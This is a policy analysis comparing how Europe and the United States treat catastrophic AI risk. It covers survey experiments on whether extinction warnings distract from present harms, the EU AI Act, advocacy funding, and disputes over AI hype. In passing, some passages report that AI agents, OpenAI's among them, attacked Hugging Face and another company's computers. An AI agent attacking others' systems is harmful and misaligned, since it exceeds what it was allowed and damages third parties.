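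The EU's regular survey, Eurobarometer, is hard to compare with Gallup's because it asks people to choose the most important issues from a prepared list. An issue missing from the list cannot score well, and the list reminds people of issues that Gallup's respondents have to come up with on their own.

The difference between worry and salience matters for European policy because the Commission tends to prioritise the issues that citizens consider important, as Koop, Reh and Bressanelli found. If Italians are uneasy about AI but more worried about wages, their views would give the Commission little reason to put AI first.

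### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of the extinction debate fear that it distracts people from present harms, and some, like Nicolas Kayser-Bril, think that this suits the industry. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people:

- Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants.
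- Study 2, in May 2024, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, in June 2024, had 4,800 Americans.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, but did not draw them at random from the population.

The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about immediate risks and the third about benefits, while the control group saw no headlines. The researchers started from real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*. This made it less likely that one group would react more strongly just because its headlines were written more sensationally.

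Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If extinction warnings distract people from immediate risks, those who read the warnings should rate these risks lower than the control group does.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at the usual 5 per cent level would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect, so the last column uses results corrected for the number of tests.

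| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
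| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | No, narrowly |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously. They did not consistently make people take present harms less seriously, and six of the seven estimated effects were increases. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. Their main concerns remained ethical problems, bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

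The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is the only result that supports the critics. It only just missed significance after correction, so it would be wrong to ignore it. But Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce it. Its published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely among its participants. They were all American, while half of those in Study 2 were British. Chance is the simplest explanation for the difference, but the article does not give separate British and American results, so a distraction effect in Britain remains possible.

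Hoes describes the finding more cautiously than the article's title does. She said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. Her caution is justified, because the experiments measured what people thought shortly after reading five headlines, and years of such headlines might have a different effect. The experiments also took place in 2024, before AI agents had attacked another company's computers, and a warning that seemed speculative then might be more persuasive now.

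A more basic limit is that participants who rate two risks don't have to choose between them. They can give both extinction and discrimination a ten, but an editor can lead the front page with only one, and a committee that spends its only free afternoon on loss of control will not hear from people whom a hiring program rejected. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

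Some institutions have made such a choice. In early 2025, the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice and Britain's AI Security Institute both gave bias less attention but kept loss of control on their agendas. These cases look like the trade-off that critics fear, but extinction warnings may not have caused it. American pressure may have contributed, and governments may have found bias politically awkward. To test the distraction claim properly, researchers would have to follow newsrooms, committees or funding bodies over time and see whether work on present harms shrank when attention to catastrophic risk grew.

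## Why do Europe and the United States treat AI risk differently?

Two differences between Europe and the United States are well documented. The EU has binding rules for the most capable models, and the United States has no federal equivalent. Catastrophic risk also came up in American election campaigns, while most European leaders left it to officials. Other supposed differences may not exist. Nobody has shown that newspapers in continental Europe neglect catastrophic risk, or that the Bundestag discusses it less than the House of Representatives does.

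In *Barreling Towards “Significant Misalignment”*, Podnar (2025) considers polarisation and gridlock in Congress among the possible explanations for the difference in law. Another reason is that EU lawmakers had a bill to amend in 2023 and American senators did not.

The difference in politics is harder to explain. The table ranks six explanations by the strength of their evidence.

| Explanation | Strength | What it mainly rests on |
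|---|---|---|
| The AI Act lets European officials treat the question as settled | Fairly strong for 2026 | Officials' public statements |
| The leading companies and their dissenting staff are American | Fairly strong for attention, weak for policy | Public record |
| US elections and money force politicians to take sides | Moderate for 2026, none for 2023 | Spending records, and journalists' accounts of the effect |
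| War, trade and dependence crowd AI risk out in Europe | Moderate for one summit, weak otherwise | Journalists' accounts |
| American advocacy groups have more money | Weak | Grant figures, with no proof of an effect |
| Europe's news audiences speak different languages | Very weak | General reasoning |

### A law to point to

If the AI Act has calmed the political debate about AI in Europe, we would expect officials to cite it whenever someone raises an alarm about AI, and demands for new rules to be stronger in places without such a law.

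After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading member of the European Parliament and a Commission spokesman both replied that the EU's AI Act already dealt with the danger. After the Dublin summit, António Costa, the president of the European Council, argued that the EU's experience with the Act would help Europe to shape international standards, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). But officials naturally praise their own law, so these statements don't prove that they would have done more without it.

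The evidence on whether an existing law reduces demand for new rules is mixed. Britain has no law comparable to the EU's AI Act, and more than 100 of its parliamentarians have asked for one. But Finland, Estonia and Hungary, where the Act applies, still asked for a European plan for serious AI incidents. EU leaders were willing to reopen the Act in 2025 when businesses complained, so treating the safety question as settled was partly a choice.

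Much of the EU's work on AI risk has passed from politicians to civil servants. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, considers the EU "furthest ahead" in overseeing the most advanced models but thinks the office lacks the capacity to enforce its standards on manipulation. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, mainly for tests that the AI Office needs to judge whether models manipulate people. Politicians have little reason to treat AI oversight as settled if the regulator relies on donors for some of its testing.

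This explanation also has a time limit. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, so it cannot account for anything that happened before then.

### American companies and American dissenters

If the location of the leading AI companies matters, attention to AI risk should be greatest near them. Much of the evidence fits this. A state senator from San Francisco wrote both of California's main bills on catastrophic risk. US senators questioned Sam Altman in person, while the European Parliament could get only a member of Anthropic's technical staff. Protests by OpenAI employees changed the company president's plans for political donations. Within Europe, Britain is home to Google DeepMind's headquarters and hosted the first AI safety summit.

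Joe Biden required AI developers to report safety tests, and Donald Trump cancelled the requirement. The companies' location alone cannot explain that reversal, because it has not changed since 2023.

The companies also oppose regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought California's SB 1047. France, too, resisted binding rules once it had its own AI company, Mistral, to protect. A country with a leading AI company therefore gets expert witnesses and whistleblowers, but it gets a powerful lobby against new rules as well. Having such companies helps to explain why Americans argue so loudly about catastrophic risk, but it would not explain why they would pass laws to reduce that risk.

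### Elections and money

After the Dublin summit, Politico reported in an article relayed by Antena 3 that electoral competition and growing spending by groups on both sides of the AI debate had pushed politicians in Washington to take clearer positions. It said the subject had not become as important politically in Europe. This is the journalists' judgement, though the spending is a matter of public record.

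Money from AI super PACs did not put catastrophic risk on the American agenda, though it may have helped to keep it there. Leading the Future, the first of the large AI super PACs, dates from August 2025, after the Senate had held its doomsday forum and California's legislature had passed SB 1047.

Technology companies spend heavily in Brussels too. Centre for Future Generations' *Strength in small numbers* cites an estimate by the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the digital industry spends a record 151 million euros a year lobbying the EU. Lobbyists use this money to influence officials and legislators, whereas a super PAC buys advertisements that voters see. The United States may therefore differ from Europe more in whom the spending targets than in how much is spent.

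The 2027 votes in several important EU countries will test whether elections alone are enough to make AI risk a political issue. If it stays out of those campaigns, American campaign money becomes a more likely cause of the difference between Europe and the United States.

### War, trade and dependence

Politico's article also describes AI as competing for attention with Europe's many other crises. The leaders' discussion in Dublin soon moved from AI to Ukraine, and the war has changed European priorities more broadly. Chatham House puts the EU's defence spending in 2025 at about 381 billion euros, nearly twice the figure of a decade earlier.

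If war draws attention away from AI risk, countries close to Russia should be among the least interested in it. Latvia fits that prediction, but Finland and Estonia, which also border Russia, made the summit's most specific safety proposal. American voters named the Iran war as one of their top priorities in 2026, but AI still became a campaign issue. The EU agreed on its rules for systemic risk in December 2023, almost two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

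Fear of a trade dispute does not explain the evidence any better. The Commission was preparing proceedings against two American AI companies by December 2026, although such fear should have led it to spare them.

Dependence on American technology is a more convincing influence. In *Europe 2031*, Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues imagine a Europe that has fallen behind in AI and cannot pay for its welfare systems or deal with AI's risks. The scenario is partly fiction, but it starts from real conditions. According to the summary on the Europe 2031 website, Europe has 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the United States has 80 per cent, and access to American models is becoming "a favour, not a right". A Microsoft outage reminded European leaders of this dependence when it disrupted EU institutions on the day of the Dublin summit and the day before.

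The European Council's preparatory note for the summit listed computing power, advanced models, chips, cloud services and AI software as areas where Europe relies on foreign suppliers. AI stayed on the leaders' agenda, but this dependence probably led them to discuss access to models instead of control over them.

Some researchers think this has led Europe to the wrong remedy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) blames Europe's weakness in AI on too little funding, divided markets and reliance on foreign infrastructure, and warns that the EU could lose its influence as a regulator without becoming technologically independent if it loosens its rules.

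### Who pays the advocates?

Groups that work on catastrophic risk have far more money in the United States than in Europe, although European donors have begun to catch up. The figures below, from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), cover giving to AI safety. The 2026 figures are plans or estimates.

| Funder | Based in | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | United States | $409 million | $1 billion |
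| OpenAI Foundation | United States | none | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | United States | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | Switzerland | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Britain and Sweden | – | $100 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Germany | – | about $10 million |

On these figures, the three American funders will give about six times as much in 2026 as the three European ones. The gap in campaigning is harder to measure, because much of Coefficient Giving's money pays for technical research, security and training. Donors also give across borders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's founding donor, Jaan Tallinn, is Estonian, and the American Future of Life Institute gave 365,000 euros to The Future Society, a non-profit that lobbies the EU on AI policy. That was nearly a fifth of the group's 2023 budget, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future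 Society*.

Data on staff numbers is scarcer. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 49 organisations doing non-technical AI safety work, such as policy research, with the equivalent of about 500 full-time staff. That total is worldwide, so it does not show how many of them work in Europe.

Lobbying registers are a poor guide to a group's influence. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) shows that the Future of Life Institute received about 38.5 million euros in gifts in 2025, almost all from one donor. The institute declared no spending and no full-time-equivalent staff for lobbying in Germany that year, although the entry names three people who lobby for it. Its American lobbying filings total only about $450,000 through March 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*.

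European groups that deal mainly with rights and democracy are much poorer. The Centre for Future Generations describes the European AI & Society Fund as the largest dedicated funder of work on technology governance in Europe, and puts its 2025 grants at about 4 million euros. The digital industry spends roughly three times that amount on lobbying the EU in an average month. The Centre has an interest here, since it is asking for more money for groups like itself, but the fund's own research describes similar problems. In its *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), some grantees said they could offer staff only short-term and almost precarious contracts, at a time when donors also faced urgent demands from Ukraine and the climate.

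Advocacy funding does not explain why the EU has the stricter law. The EU adopted binding duties while its advocates were short of money. Advocates in the United States had more, but California's strictest bill was vetoed. Donors may also be following attention more than creating it when they fund groups close to the companies and to Congress.

Funding may explain the narrower question of which risks advocates raise. Many donors to the European AI & Society Fund want to know how AI affects social justice, democracy and human rights, according to the fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. The large American funders in the table are more concerned with catastrophe.

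### Many languages

An alarming story may spread less easily among the EU's 27 national audiences, with their 24 official languages, than in one country with a shared press. The best available example is a set of newspaper comments on the 2025 Paris summit, collected by The Week. A columnist in Prague feared that Europe would "miss the boat" if it kept focusing on regulation. One in Luxembourg complained about deepfakes and fraud, and one in Madrid described a dilemma in which protecting citizens could anger Washington.

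A few columns, probably chosen because they disagree, cannot test the explanation. American outlets also disagree about AI's dangers, despite sharing a language. Stories also cross borders in Europe, as when Romanian and Greek news sites relayed Politico's reports from Brussels in 2026. To test the explanation, researchers would have to compare how long the same warning stayed in the news in several languages.

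### Do warnings of extinction serve the companies?

Some Europeans discount warnings about AI because they think AI companies profit from them. This doubt cannot explain much of the transatlantic difference, because Trump also dismissed the fear of extinction. It is still relevant to whether Europe is wrong to be calm.

Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch makes the most forceful version of the argument. He thinks AI executives talk about extinction to avoid rules on discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms. He finds the strategy unusual, because even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. But he sees a precedent in Elon Musk, who in his account promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block a high-speed railway in California. Kayser-Bril thinks politicians and journalists could relate to extinction more easily than to statistical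 bias, and that AI executives probably noticed how well the story worked rather than agreeing on a plan in secret.

His history is less reliable than his account of the motive. He writes that US government documents from 2016 never list societal collapse among AI's risks, but a White House committee considered that year whether AI might escape human control. He also writes that Ursula von der Leyen pushed to water down the AI Act a few months after she repeated the extinction warning, but the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus more than two years after she repeated it.

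The omnibus itself is better evidence for his argument. It delayed rules on present harms and kept those on loss of control, as one would expect if catastrophe had displaced other concerns. But the main beneficiaries were not the American developers whose executives had issued the warnings. In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also found no consistent sign that reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms.

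### The letter to von der Leyen

There is also a dispute over how capable AI is and whose claims about it the Commission believes. In a May 2025 speech on the EU budget, von der Leyen said that "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050" but now expected it the following year. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission for the documents behind this statement. He writes in EUobserver that he waited more than four months, until the European Ombudsman intervened, and then received references to essays and books by technology executives. The National (2025) identifies the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

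On 10 November 2025, the council published a letter from 73 scientists asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). They called the executives' forecasts marketing, driven by profit and ideology. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) report in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed a week later. They see the same speculation in the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence. They also point to the downsides of the resulting enthusiasm, such as plans to triple Europe's data centre capacity when data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

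A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI within a year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson added that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios (quoted in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). This position is reasonable but milder than von der Leyen's.

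The scholars were right to criticize the sources. A public body should not base a forecast on claims by people who sell the product, and the Commission had alternatives, such as the international scientific report on AI safety that governments had commissioned after the Bletchley summit. But a poorly sourced forecast can still be accurate. Eight months after the letter, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which supports the Commission's view that progress was fast more than it supports the charge of hype.

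The letter is also weaker evidence for AlgorithmWatch's argument than it appears. Von der Leyen used the forecast in 2025 to argue for different spending, but in 2026 she used similar forecasts to ask for slower development. The companies gained from the 2025 argument because it encouraged governments to buy and build AI. They have less clearly gained from the 2026 request, although several of their leaders supported it.

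### Warnings from outside the industry

Many of the people who warn about AI do not work for AI companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and more than 30 countries and organisations, including the EU, nominated members of its advisory panel. According to the report (Bengio, 2026), the panel gave only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and warned of "profound risks" to society and humanity (Boursorama, *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA*, 2026).

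The line between independent scientists and companies is not always clear. In September 2026 Hinton co-wrote a report on a possible "intelligence explosion" with senior executives from OpenAI and Anthropic. Advocacy funding can also be tied to AI companies. Anthropic helps to fund the network that supports stricter AI laws, and the OpenAI Foundation, soon to be one of the largest funders of AI safety, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Other funders try to avoid the suspicion these ties create. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their staff, and Coefficient Giving says that by default it donates its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity.

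The companies' lobbying is the stronger evidence against Kayser-Bril's argument. If they had been using talk of catastrophe to avoid other rules, we would expect them to have at least accepted duties to prevent catastrophe, but the industry fought such duties in both Brussels and California. Executives may still have used the warnings to look responsible or to advertise how powerful their products were.

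The British journalist Tom Chivers, who edited *Europe 2031*, writes in Semafor that many senior people in the field were already worried about what AI might do when he wrote a book on the subject in 2019, before AI was a huge industry. This is good evidence that the fear came before the business motive, though a sincere belief can still be commercially useful. Chivers admits that he doesn't know who is right. He compares those who warn about AI to the physicists who thought that splitting the atom could produce a terrible weapon while others called the idea "moonshine". The comparison is persuasive partly because everyone knows which physicists were right, but many other expert alarms have turned out to be false. It still supports his modest conclusion that Europe should treat catastrophe as a real possibility.

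Chivers also thinks this shouldn't stop Europe from building a safe AI industry of its own. The two aims are compatible in principle, and Finland and Estonia tried to combine them in their letter before the Dublin summit. But Mistral, the only European company Chivers considers anywhere near the frontier, lobbied in 2023 against binding rules for models like its own.
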